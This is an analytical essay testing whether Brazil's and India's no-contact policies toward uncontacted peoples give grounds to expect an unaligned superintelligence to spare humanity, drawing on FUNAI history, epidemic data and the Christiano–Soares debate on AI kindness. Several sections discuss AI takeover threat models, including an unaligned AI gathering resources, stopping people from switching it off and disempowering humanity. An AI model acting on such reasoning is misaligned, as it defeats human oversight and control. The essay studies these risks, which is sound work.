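# Human no-contact policies and whether a superintelligent AI would spare humanity: where the comparison fails

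## The argument from no-contact policies and how to test it

Uncontacted peoples are Indigenous peoples, or groups within larger ones, who avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. Some states where they live, including Brazil and India, forbid anyone to seek them out, even though a small part of one police force could overrun them. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a hopeful precedent. If states leave alone people they could easily overrun, an AI far more powerful than humanity might leave humanity alone too. The strength of this argument depends on why the states hold back and whether anything similar could restrain an AI.

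### Who the uncontacted peoples are

"Uncontacted" is slightly misleading, since these people usually know that outsiders exist. Most own metal tools, which they get by trading with neighbouring peoples, taking them from villages or picking up what others have abandoned. Some shout warnings from a distance. Brazilians mostly call them "isolated", and the term in international law is peoples "in voluntary isolation". They avoid outsiders by choice, often because of earlier massacres or epidemics.

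The fullest count is in Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), which the London campaign group published in October 2025. It gives at least 196 peoples and groups in 10 countries. Brazil has 124 of them, Peru 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13, while Venezuela, Ecuador and Paraguay have eight between them. Outside South America there are four in Indonesia, two on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands and at least two in West Papua, which Survival International lists apart from Indonesia although Indonesian forces control it. (The country figures add up to slightly more than 196 because some peoples move across borders, and the total counts them once.)

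The total counts separate groups in Brazil and whole peoples elsewhere. FUNAI, Brazil's federal agency for Indigenous affairs, lists each group separately, so the uncontacted Yanomami appear eight times. The Mashco Piro of Peru appear once, although their roughly 750 people live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. They are the most numerous uncontacted people, while some other groups consist of a few survivors. Survival International knew of about 70 uncontacted peoples in 2000, and the number has risen since then because the evidence has improved.

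It reports that some 96% of the peoples and groups face a threat from resource extraction, that logging alone threatens nearly 65%, and that almost half could be wiped out within ten years if present activity continues. Survival International campaigns for these peoples, which may bias its figures. Its stated rule is to count a group only when there are at least two well-tested direct accounts of it, or evidence that a government has verified. The ten-year figure is a forecast by advocates and is much less certain than the count.

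### What a no-contact policy forbids

A no-contact policy is a state's rule that no one, including its officials, may seek out an uncontacted people or enter their land. Survival International wants every government to adopt a version that keeps out companies, missionaries and tourists. Officials may watch the perimeter, look for signs of intruders and keep medical teams ready in case contact happens anyway. They may enter only to protect the land.

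No-contact policies ban friendly visits as well as hostile ones, for two reasons. The first is that uncontacted peoples have no immunity to many common infections. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people. The second is consent. International law requires the free, prior and informed consent of an Indigenous people before outsiders do anything on its land, but asking an uncontacted people for consent would put their lives at risk. *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (Grattan, 2025), an Associated Press article, quotes Subhra Bhattacharjee, head of the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets forestry standards. She argues that outsiders therefore have to proceed as if the answer were no.

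No-contact policies do not cover every group. In Brazil, which has one of the older policies, 36 of the 124 groups live on land that is neither recognized nor protected as Indigenous territory. Grattan also reports that Peru's Congress recently rejected a proposed reserve on the Yavari-Mirim.

### Superintelligence, unaligned AI and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly every task, including planning, persuasion, engineering and military strategy as well as mathematics. None exists yet. Because its advantage would be so broad, people compare the gap between such a system and humanity to the gap between a modern state and a few hundred hunters.

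An unaligned AI has goals that its makers did not intend and that do not include human welfare as a main aim. Developers train a modern AI on examples and rewards rather than writing out its goals line by line, so it can end up pursuing something other than what they had in mind. Such an AI need not hate anyone to have a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. The forum essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* points out that a system built to cure cancer and one built to compute digits of pi would both have that reason, because both would need computing power, energy and physical security.

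An AI takeover happens when unaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher's forum thread, objects that the phrase, read literally, also fits AIs that win legal rights and get hired to run society. Here, the term covers only unaligned AIs, whether or not they use violence. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers the East India Company as a model of a slow takeover. The trading firm acquired an army, collected taxes and made laws in India long before Britain formally ruled there.

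*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gives four premises for expecting a takeover. First, it will be practically possible by 2100 to build AI that could disempower humanity. Second, if it is possible, competition and poor coordination will lead someone to build it. Third, alignment is a hard technical problem and many developers will be involved, so some of the powerful systems will be unaligned. Fourth, disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of unaligned goals. Each premise has critics, but the argument from no-contact policies disputes none of them. It assumes a takeover and concerns how the AI would then treat humanity.

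### The argument

In *Pink Shoggoths*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, Yuli_Ban (2023) asked what alignment would look like in practice. One commenter answered with the example of the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean and whom India leaves alone. The commenter calls the imbalance of power between them and modern civilisation a crude imitation of what humanity can expect with a superintelligence. The Sentinelese bring India almost no benefit, occupy an island that could serve other purposes, and have killed people who came too close. India could remove or absorb them, but the commenter argues that it refrains because people today respect their autonomy, and that a superintelligence might well think about humanity in the same way.

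In steps, and widened to other states, the argument runs:

1. States such as India and Brazil could overrun the uncontacted peoples inside their borders whenever they chose.
2. The states gain almost nothing from these peoples, who live on land with other uses.
3. The states leave them alone all the same, and order everybody else to do so.
4. After a takeover, a superintelligence would stand to humanity roughly as these states stand to uncontacted peoples.
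5. So a superintelligence might leave humanity alone.

The comment also describes the Sentinelese as nearly Paleolithic and unable to make fire. Survival International treats "stone age" talk as a stereotype that officials use to justify forced settlement, and reports that the islanders look healthy from a distance. The argument doesn't depend on this description, only on the gap in power. Step 3 is weaker because it describes the rules more accurately than it describes what happens in the forest, where loggers and gold miners enter despite the rules.

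A bigger difficulty is that the comment is about an *aligned* superintelligence. It is unsurprising that an AI that shares human values would spare humanity. The argument is more interesting when applied to an unaligned AI, but also much more doubtful, because it depends entirely on a respect for autonomy that such an AI might not have.

The person who replied in the thread agreed that being left alone is better than extinction but wanted more from a superintelligence, something like Christian charity, and added that the Sentinelese too would be better off living more like everyone else. These points concern whether isolation is a good thing to hope for. They don't address whether we can infer how AIs would act from how states act.

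Others draw the opposite lesson from the same history. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs with even slight regard for humans would keep them alive, because doing so would take so few resources. A commenter disagreed, writing that humanity has a poor record of making sacrifices for the weak, citing Indigenous peoples and extinct species, and that there is no reason to expect better of AIs trained on human data. In the commenter's view, AIs would have to want to spare humans strongly enough to actually do it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* makes the pessimistic case at length, using the examples of Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and the European partition of Africa. Its closest parallel is the British colonisation of Australia, where settlers seized the land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible.

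Counting cases is a bad way to judge an analogy, and so is counting resemblances. A count of cases would favor the pessimists, since history has many more conquests than no-contact policies.

### A test for differences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of arguments by analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably, or at least plausibly, has that feature too. Here the source is a state facing an uncontacted people, the target is a superintelligence facing humanity, and the further feature is restraint.

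An argument like this can't be judged by adding up the likenesses and subtracting the differences, because some likenesses are irrelevant to the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as". Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody concludes that lines of the same length do. A likeness can also count against the conclusion. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes give some support to the idea of life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, because it too is freezing. But cold hinders life, so this extra likeness makes the case for life on Mars today weaker than the case for life on ancient Mars.

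The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an argument from analogy should rest on causal connections within the source. The inferred feature must be causally connected to the respects in which the source and target are alike, and its causes must not include anything the target is known to lack. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, but then discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. By Hesse's standard the analogy failed, because conservation was central to how the fluid behaved.

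Hesse's conditions are too strict as they stand. Benjamin Franklin rightly guessed that metal points would attract lightning from a list of twelve properties it shared with laboratory electricity, and he knew of no cause that tied those twelve to the thirteenth. Paul Bartha's version, from 2010, is looser. It asks for a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the one to be carried over, whether causal or of some other kind, and then for some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. What defeats the argument is a *critical* disanalogy, a difference that touches the connection itself. (A disanalogy is any difference between the two cases that weakens the inference.)

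The argument from no-contact policies relies on a causal connection between the states' situation and their restraint. A difference between their situation and the AI's therefore counts against the argument only if it removes something that caused the states to hold back and nothing in the AI's situation has the same effect. Anything that does have the same effect is a counterpart, even if it looks nothing like the original cause.

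States ban even well-meaning visitors in large part because visitors can spread disease. An AI cannot infect anyone, so this reason for avoiding contact doesn't apply to it, and it is hard to think of another reason why a well-meaning AI would harm humans merely by making contact. This difference therefore matters, at least to any hope that a superintelligence would keep out of human affairs altogether.

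Humans will have built the AI, whereas no uncontacted people built Brazil. This difference removes none of the causes of restraint, because the Brazilian government doesn't leave these peoples alone on the grounds that they had no hand in founding Brazil. The difference might even supply a similar cause in the AI's case, if the builders manage to give the AI some concern for people, but that has to be shown separately.

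The same test applies to the pessimistic analogies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that conquerors often treated conquered populations badly because they were extracting something useful from them, and that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans. That removes one cause of cruelty, but not the one in Australia, where the settlers wanted the land.

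John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule for analogies can replace knowledge of the particular facts. His doubt is useful here because we can use the test to decide what to look for, but we have to study the cases to learn what made a given state hold back. We know far less about superintelligence, the other side of the comparison. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and turn on an axis. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about what else might be relevant, while Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little. The claim in the forum comment, that a superintelligence *might* think as India does, is similarly modest, so it is easy to accept but not very reassuring.

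Six possible causes of the states' restraint need testing. First, officials and voters may hold back because uncontacted people are human beings like themselves. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have argued over whether an AI would care even a little about humans. Second, human-rights law gives uncontacted peoples a claim to their land and a right to refuse contact, and courts can rule against a state that ignores it. Third, states enforce their bans against trespassers, as India does around North Sentinel Island. Fourth, the land may hold little that the state badly wants. Fifth, outside campaigners put pressure on governments and companies on a people's behalf. Sixth, the gap in power can narrow, and a people too weak to resist today may one day have votes, allies and lawyers.

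## Brazil, 1987: why the state stopped seeking contact

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil sent expeditions into the forest to find isolated peoples and draw them into national life. It stopped in 1987, though the gap in power between the state and these peoples had not narrowed, so something else must explain the change.

### Contact as a form of protection

Brazil founded its Indian Protection Service (SPI), headed by the army officer Cândido Rondon, in 1910. Rondon was once riding near a village when an arrow struck his bandolier. His officers wanted to retaliate, but he told them that they were the invaders and should "die if necessary, never kill". Sydney Possuelo, who later led the 1987 change, tells the story in Mongabay's *Q&A with Sydney Possuelo, the most prominent specialist in isolated Indigenous peoples* (2023). He made the phrase the motto of his own teams.

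Officials sought contact because they believed that civilisation belonged to all mankind and that they should bring isolated peoples in to share it, as Possuelo explains in Angelo's *Q&A With Iconoclast Who Makes First Contact With Amazonian Tribes* (2007). Contact also suited people who wanted land. Owners of rubber forests paid for expeditions to clear out the inhabitants, and by Possuelo's account the SPI even sold Indigenous land with the people still on it. The government closed the SPI in 1967 after allegations of corruption, violence and genocide. FUNAI replaced it and continued to seek contact.

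The field agents who led the expeditions were called *sertanistas*. In the 1970s the military government was cutting roads through the Amazon, and it sent them ahead to "pacify" whoever lived in the way. *Isolated groups*, a history by the Brazilian non-profit Instituto Socioambiental, reports that the Waimiri Atroari fell from around 3,000 people to 500 after a highway crossed their land, and that the Cinta-Larga fell from about 5,000 in the 1960s to no more than 1,000 by 1986. The Panará suffered a similar collapse. In testimony that Mongabay reprints, a Matis woman whose people met outsiders in the 1970s later told an anthropologist that her whole family had died except two baby brothers, and that all they got in return was a few machetes.

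Possuelo himself made first contact with seven peoples. He describes the case of the Arara, who live near Altamira in the state of Pará, as decisive. FUNAI had been trying to approach them for nine years when, in December 1979, arrows badly wounded several of its workers. It sent for Possuelo, who asked for medical staff, a helicopter and the removal of settlers from the area, because he knew viruses had killed more Indigenous people than anything else.

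Nine months later some Arara came out of the forest and asked to see the city. When they returned, a few stayed with the team and the others went home to their longhouse. Then people began to cough. The team gave antibiotics to those within reach and sent search parties after the rest, who found a number of them dead. One was a woman whose daughter, five or six years old, lay on top of her trying to nurse. These people died even though Possuelo had brought everything he could think of.

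Possuelo proposed that FUNAI should find out where isolated peoples lived, close their land to outsiders and leave them alone. Some colleagues objected that this would deny them the glory of revealing new peoples to the world. He answered that a sertanista's glory "should be in defending a people he will never see".

Possuelo tells this story with himself as the hero. In 2007 he described a slower process, with no single moment of revelation and ten years of work before anyone listened. He also had allies. In October 1986 missionaries, anthropologists, lawyers and Indigenous representatives met to protest against a FUNAI plan to "attract" the last isolated groups, which they suspected was meant to clear the way for development projects. In June 1987 Possuelo's own meeting of sertanistas decided that FUNAI should contact only groups in danger and stop making contact to free land for construction.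 In July FUNAI issued the first ordinances and set up a unit for isolated peoples, with Possuelo in charge.

### How the policy works

Officials had to work out how to draw the borders of a territory whose inhabitants none of them had met. *Povos indígenas isolados no Brasil e a política indigenista*, by Fabrício Amorim, then a coordinator at FUNAI, describes how a team from the agency did this in the state of Rondônia. Loggers had overrun a biological reserve there, and an isolated people had planted hundreds of sharpened stakes along the loggers' roads. The team recorded camps, paths and food remains until it could show how these people used the land. In the 1990s the government marked out the Massaco Indigenous Land, the first for the sole use of an isolated people. It removed the invaders, and the people of Massaco are still isolated.

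FUNAI still works this way. Low flights and satellite images show houses and gardens, and trackers gather the remaining evidence on foot. *Arqueologia do presente*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, describes what they look for. A hammock tied to an unusually sturdy stake suggests a pregnant woman, and stakes for a tiny hammock some months later suggest she has had the baby. Staff need up-to-date tests for contagious diseases before they set out, and they turn back if they hear voices.

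FUNAI has 114 records of isolated groups and has confirmed 29 of them. Survival International counts ten more groups in Brazil than FUNAI has on record. Fábio Ribeiro, an anthropologist who runs a group that monitors the policy, says isolated groups tend to get protection only after they are confirmed. In O Povo's *Brasil lidera número de povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção* (2025), FUNAI's coordinator for isolated peoples acknowledges the backlog but says many unconfirmed groups already live inside protected areas.

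A 1996 decree lets FUNAI control who enters any area where it has confirmed that isolated people live. Its field units, called "protection fronts", control entry from bases inside Indigenous lands. They may also leave machetes and axes in the forest when a group seems to be approaching villages in search of tools. Sertanistas once used the same gifts to draw isolated groups into contact, but the units now leave them so that a group can get tools without a dangerous meeting.

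FUNAI may still make contact in an emergency, such as an epidemic. In 2014, after a neighbouring people met six members of an isolated Korubo group, FUNAI sent a team to the other 15 and found three cases of malaria among the newly contacted. Possuelo also made an exception for a few survivors stranded between ranches. In Costa's *Entrevista com Sidney Possuelo* (1999), he describes a man living alone in Rondônia whom his staff were trying to reach. They put out food for him, and he shot an arrow at the pot. When isolated people approach first, as a group of Awá did in November 2026, officials have orders not to force contact and to prepare for an outbreak.

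The no-contact policy takes staff and money. For more than twenty years FUNAI kept a base on the Envira river, near Peru, partly to stop armed neighbours from going upriver to kill the isolated people there. Isolated archers attacked the base several times, and its staff never went after them. FUNAI closed it in 2011, after drug traffickers repeatedly invaded and funds ran short. Three years later a group from the area walked into a village downstream and showed FUNAI's staff their gunshot scars. Amorim thinks the closure may have contributed.

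A national government can also easily damage the policy. *Povos indígenas isolados ante as políticas da extrema direita brasileira no governo* (Aparicio, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) describes Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, from 2019 to 2022, as the first break with it since 1987. His government cut FUNAI's budget by as much as 40% and put a former missionary in charge of isolated peoples. Three field agents who worked on behalf of isolated peoples died violently in those years. The Supreme Court ordered emergency measures against invaders and upheld the ban on missionaries. The 1987 decision has lasted only because people with some power have kept defending it.

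### How deadly contact was

Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, quantified what the sertanistas saw. They searched ethnographic sources and news reports for outbreaks and found usable records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, with more than 11,000 deaths. Measles, influenza and malaria made up three quarters of the cases. For each epidemic, they calculated the share of the population that died per year. The median was 18% and the mean 25%, with a range from under 1% to 97%.

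They then fitted a model in which this death rate, *m*, depends on the calendar year, *t*, and on the number of years since first peaceful contact, *s*:

ln *m* = −1.422 − 0.031*s* − 0.016(*t* − 1963)

The model also includes a separate baseline for each society. For an epidemic in the year of contact (*s* = 0), it gives a death rate of 24% in 1963 and about 10% in 2015. So contact has become less deadly over time, and a people's risk also falls the longer it has been in contact.

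These percentages from Walker and colleagues give the deaths from one epidemic over a year, so they are not directly comparable with Survival International's higher figure of more than 80% for newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. Epidemics recurred about every seven years on average, and more often soon after contact. Ignoring births, a people that loses a quarter of its members in each of six epidemics is left with 18% of its original number. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, an article about the Covid-19 pandemic, cites an actual loss on that scale, a fall of 90% among the Nambikwara in the eight years to 1956.

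The forecast for 2015 is less reliable than the historical findings. Only four of the epidemics happened after 2000, and two of those were hepatitis, which is rarely fatal. All four killed fewer than 5%, which is encouraging, but some of the deadliest missionary contacts are missing from the data because nobody documented them well. Each of the two time trends, taken alone, also explains only about a fifth of the variation, so a planner could predict very little about the next contact from an average of 10%.

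### The dispute over planned contact

Two of these researchers, Walker and Hill (2015), called on governments to replace "leave them alone" policies with controlled contact, with doctors on hand around the clock and supplies of food. Most defenders of isolated peoples found this shocking. In *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, Walker and Hill argued that loggers, miners and drug traffickers meet these peoples anyway, and bring infections but no medicine.

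Kim Hill concluded from contacts he had seen that a team can bring deaths close to zero if it stays for years. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists treated a newly contacted band of 25 Ache in Paraguay with antibiotics, and one person died. Among the Yora of Peru, missionaries gave good care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks.

*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) used satellite images to track the forest clearings of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was growing. The other seven had an estimated 120 people or fewer each and showed no sizable growth. Walker and colleagues therefore advised governments to leave growing groups in isolation and to contact the others only if they could do it well. Where governments couldn't, or where the people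 refused contact, the advice was to protect the land better.

Critics attacked the proviso. In *Isolated tribes* (2015), a letter to *Science*, Conrad Feather of the rights group Forest Peoples Programme replied that oil companies, loggers and governments eager for the land would take over any programme of contact. Peru had already opened about a third of the Yora's reserve to gas extraction under a policy that was supposed to leave them alone. In a letter printed beside Feather's, the anthropologist John Bodley added that contact could simply mean joining the world's poor. Survival International (2015) called the editorial "dangerous and misleading" and said the contacts it held up as examples had been catastrophic.

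Walker and Hill have a fair case on the medical question, since outcomes clearly depend on care, but their critics are more convincing on politics. Hill's own examples show teams leaving too early, and a government that cannot keep a river base open is unlikely to keep doctors in the forest for a decade. It is also impossible to tell from the satellite data alone what to do about a group that is not growing. If invaders are keeping it from growing, removing them might help as much as contact would.

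What the isolated peoples want is also disputed. Walker and colleagues report that people interviewed after contact agree that they had stayed away mostly because they feared extermination and slavery, and that they wanted steel tools and new ideas. If so, isolation is more a response to a threat than a preference, and removing the threat might change it. But these interviews leave out everyone who died after contact and everyone who still refuses it. Feather answers that the reasons for staying away belong to the people themselves, and that outsiders should secure the land and let them decide if and when to come out.

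Nobody in this dispute wished the isolated peoples harm. Possuelo told the London Review of Books that both contacting them and not contacting them are bad. Goodwill alone doesn't settle whether to contact a weaker people. An AI that cared about humans might reason like Hill, decide that they were in danger from disease or one another, and intervene.

### Which motives depend on being human

Brazil stopped seeking contact in 1987 for several reasons. Contact was killing people, and the agents saw the dead as fellow human beings and felt responsible because they had brought the disease themselves. Possuelo also argued that marking out land costs the government much less than making contact.

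The deaths best explain the timing, but they were not enough on their own to change the policy. Disease had followed contact for centuries, and the road-builders of the 1970s went ahead anyway. The deaths became a reason to stop only when people who cared about them gained some influence over policy. An AI cannot infect anyone, so even one that cared about human deaths as much as Possuelo did would need a different reason to avoid contact.

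Possuelo says that people who receive manufactured goods they can neither make nor earn lose their autonomy and become dependent on the state. The same could happen to humans who received everything they needed from a superintelligence. But this would matter only to an AI that valued human independence, which is a lot to assume of an unaligned AI.

The agents' statements show that they saw isolated people as fellow humans. Asked how the Indians would feel about his policy, Possuelo put himself in their place and said he would want no white people in his life, and no FUNAI either. In *Uncontacted tribes*, an essay for Survival International, he hopes that future contacts will be "more brotherly, more human". Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* explains that Brazilian law treats isolated people as citizens, with the right to vote and to public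 health care if they ever want them.

Officials cared what happened to isolated peoples because they saw them as fellow humans. This motive depends on being human more directly than the others do, and an AI could not have it in the same form. Rondon and many missionaries had it too, but it led them to seek contact. Officials learned to stay away only after seeing the deaths that followed contact.

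A sense of responsibility is less specific to humans. It requires an agent to recognize that its own actions caused harm and to care at least somewhat about that harm. A superintelligence could certainly recognize the harm it caused, but whether it would care depends on its goals. Christiano and Soares disagree in part about whether training could give it such a motive.

The budget argument, which might seem the most likely to apply to an indifferent AI because it doesn't depend on sympathy, only compares leaving people alone with sending an expedition to befriend them. Someone who just wants the land has a cheaper option, which is to take it and ignore whoever lives there, as loggers in Brazil already do.

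### The peoples who are left

Brazil's policy covers only peoples who were still isolated in 1987. By then outsiders had been seizing land, taking slaves and spreading disease for nearly five centuries, and most of the peoples they could easily reach had died or come under outside control. The Javari valley has perhaps the largest concentration of isolated groups in the world. National Geographic describes them as mostly descendants of massacre survivors who scattered into remote headwaters.

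Statisticians call this a selection effect, which means that the way cases enter a sample distorts what the sample shows. The argument from no-contact policies depends on how often the strong have spared the weak, out of all the times they have met. But the treatment of today's isolated peoples shows how a state treats the few who escaped everything that came before. Judging from them alone makes the strong look much gentler than they have been.

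The distortion affects our view of why states show restraint as well as how often they do. A people that survived because its land was hard to reach usually lives where outsiders had not yet found the land worth the trouble, so a state that leaves it alone may be showing respect or may just have little to gain. Massaco is some evidence of respect, because the government expelled loggers who were already there, though it had earlier made the area a nature reserve. The two explanations will become easier to tell apart as states have more to gain from the land. FUNAI's coordinator told O Povo that isolated peoples now live in the last refuges of natural resources, and that he expects the pressure on them to grow exponentially. Of 55 groups that FUNAI has confirmed or is studying, 80% are surrounded by applications to mine rare earths and other critical minerals.

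Distance would not protect humanity from an AI, which would begin in human data centres, run on human power grids, and want many of the same things as humans from the start. It also could not learn restraint as Brazil did, by destroying some peoples and then sparing others, because there is only one humanity. It would have to learn restraint from the historical record, or already care enough about humans to spare them.

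## Christiano and Soares on whether an AI would care a little about humans

No AI could see humans as fellow humans, as Brazil's field agents saw isolated peoples, but it might have some weaker concern for them. In a 2023 essay, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce concern for other beings, so an AI will have such concern only if something in how it is made produces it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He did not dispute that claim, but he objected to a further idea that he found in the essay and in the writing of Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all just to use their atoms.

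### How little would be enough

Christiano used the word "kindness" narrowly, to mean an agent devoting some of its resources to helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. He measured it as a fraction of the agent's total resources. Soares renamed it "pseudokindness" because he thought the everyday word carried too many associations. "Slight caring" is a plainer name for the bottom of the scale, around a billionth or a trillionth of an agent's resources. A trillionth of a $50,000 annual income is five millionths of a cent.

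A motive that weak could save humanity only if sparing humanity required the AI to give up almost nothing it wanted, and whether it would is a separate argument. Christiano also set aside any AI that wanted humans gone, and discussed one that had nothing against humans and very little to gain from their deaths.

### Christiano's case

Christiano's evidence was how people treat weaker beings, such as cows. People kill enormous numbers of cows for food and other things they want, but not for arbitrarily small gains. They also care a little whether actual cows get what cows want, which is different from liking the look of cows in a field. He thought it safe to say that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak beings in general, with only a small part of that going to cows.

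Christiano read Soares and Yudkowsky as putting about 90% on an AI's fraction being below a trillionth. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and their fraction is above a millionth. Christiano found it strange to be so confident that the next kind of mind would have a fraction a million times smaller.

He also thought that a messy mind has more chances to be kind. Human preferences are a jumble that varies within one person as well as between people. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If an AI had *N* separate drives, each with probability *p* of being a kind one, the chance of at least one kind drive would be

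1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a thousand drives and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, this comes to 63%. The formula assumes that the drives are independent, and Christiano said the argument gets stronger the less correlated they are. Drives from a single training process may be heavily correlated, which would leave far fewer independent chances.

He argued that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove so small a trait, because an agent that gives away a trillionth of its resources performs almost exactly as well as one that gives away nothing. Whether a mind ends up slightly kind therefore depends on accidents in how that sort of mind develops, and nobody knows much about those accidents.

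Yudkowsky listed the accidents that he thought made humans kind. Humans needed to trade favours and weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. They lived among allies, used empathy to predict one another, and picked up religions and a belief in objective morality. Christiano summarised this view as saying that kindness depended on so many things that aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind and machine-learning systems roughly none. Christiano himself drew the opposite conclusion from the list, arguing that if ten unrelated things each pushed humans towards kindness, other minds will probably have some influences of their own that do the same. He also argued that because such influences add together, they tend to average out, so a longer list makes it less likely that humans are an extreme case.

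Reasoning from the human example may be biased. A species that loves art might expect every mind to love art, only because it happened to notice that trait in itself. Christiano replied that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind, whatever the species itself was like.

AI systems also have sources of kindness that were absent from human evolution. Developers train language models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward answers that people like. Users also expect the models to seem kind. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thought such pressures would produce only a distorted version of the intended trait, much as evolution produced humans who eat ice cream and use condoms. Christiano pointed out that humans ended up kind even though the pressures on them look weaker.

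One counterargument did impress Christiano, which is that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever. If it had kept optimising them afterwards, they would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers, by contrast, keep optimising an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano thought this mattered only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he granted that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability will stop being kind.

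People who later discussed the exchange extended this worry beyond training. After a takeover, many AIs might compete for resources and build their own successors, and those that spent nothing on humans could slowly crowd out the rest. That wouldn't happen if the AIs agreed to stop competing, or if one of them gained an unbeatable lead early.

The human record is also less encouraging than Christiano suggests. People spend far more on raising animals for slaughter than on helping them, and they have often shown no kindness to humans outside their own group. Christiano's argument allows for the slaughter, because he claimed only that people don't kill for trivial gains. But then how people treat cows doesn't show what they would do for a moderate gain. At Massaco, loggers overran a reserve where an isolated people was living because they wanted the money from the timber.

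### Soares's reply

Soares began by conceding that he thought living humans had a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI cared enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on satisfying weak agents' preferences, and did it in precisely the right way. His objections were all about whether an AI would do it in the right way.

Soares said first that the trait is badly underdefined. An AI might satisfy people by granting their wishes, in which case only the most careful wishers would survive and do well. It might instead go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Soares gave the example of a baby. An AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He was sure that a superintelligence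 could work out which answer humans would consider correct, but he doubted that it would care about that answer more than about the many others.

Soares next denied that humans, Christiano's only example of kind minds, are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead set the fish on a path to becoming beings who understood friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply carry out its wishes.

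The fish example also shows how an agent can fail to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something it likes. This can happen if the agent likes a close alternative better, even when the original would take few resources. An AI that was mildly fond of humans might be fonder of an altered version of them, and Soares was sceptical that it would spend resources on both.

Soares thought that there are many ways to care about weak agents, that humans arrived at one of them by accident, and that an AI would probably arrive at another. In most cases, he expected humans to end up dead rather than alive in some altered form. He hadn't really tried to quantify this and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

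Christiano thought this misdescribed how people ordinarily help others. When people try to help someone who hates the help, they usually try something else. He said some utilitarians might press on, but most people would ask those they meant to help, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and leave them alive. He imagined a weaker species debating what humans would do when they arrived. One member says humans gain nothing by killing the species and seem a tiny bit kind, so they might leave it a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that humans will remake the species in a way as bad as murder. Christiano clearly thought the second speaker was unreasonable.

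Soares answered that he worried more about help people would accept than about help they would hate. People with inconsistent preferences might approve of every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. For example, teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another commenter asked why the stronger party couldn't then leave the weaker one alone, since anyone who fears that giving aliens power would ruin them can choose not to give it.

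By the end of the discussion, Soares thought there was at least a one in a thousand chance that stray drives commonly turn into preferences about whatever agents already exist. This made him somewhat more inclined to think that an unaligned AI would keep humans and warp them.

Christiano has the better argument on whether an AI would care about humans at all. With one observed case and no good theory of where kindness comes from, a probability near zero is hard to justify. Soares is more convincing about the form that caring would take, but his inference from "many ways of caring" to "dead humans" is weak. Most of the ways he describes involve keeping people alive, at least at first, and a wish not to die must be among the easiest human preferences for an AI to detect.

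Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how alignment might fail. If training gives an AI a distorted version of what its developers wanted, some concern for humans could easily survive. If the AI instead ends up with unrelated goals and behaves well only while it has to, there is little reason to expect any concern for humans.

### Editing the humans it kept

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they discuss the hope that AIs will preserve humans as conservationists preserve nature. They mainly expect an AI to have strange goals of its own and no drive to preserve humans, but they also ask what would follow if it had one.

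Conservationists campaign to save pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. People who want to preserve nature also have other values, and by those values parts of nature are horrible. Many people would happily eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm flies and botflies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. With perfect technology, humans might keep these insects but alter them so that the larvae numbed their host or the adults laid their eggs in plants.

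An AI that wanted to preserve humans would also have other values. It might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find the screwworm, and breed humans who have no loneliness or no music.

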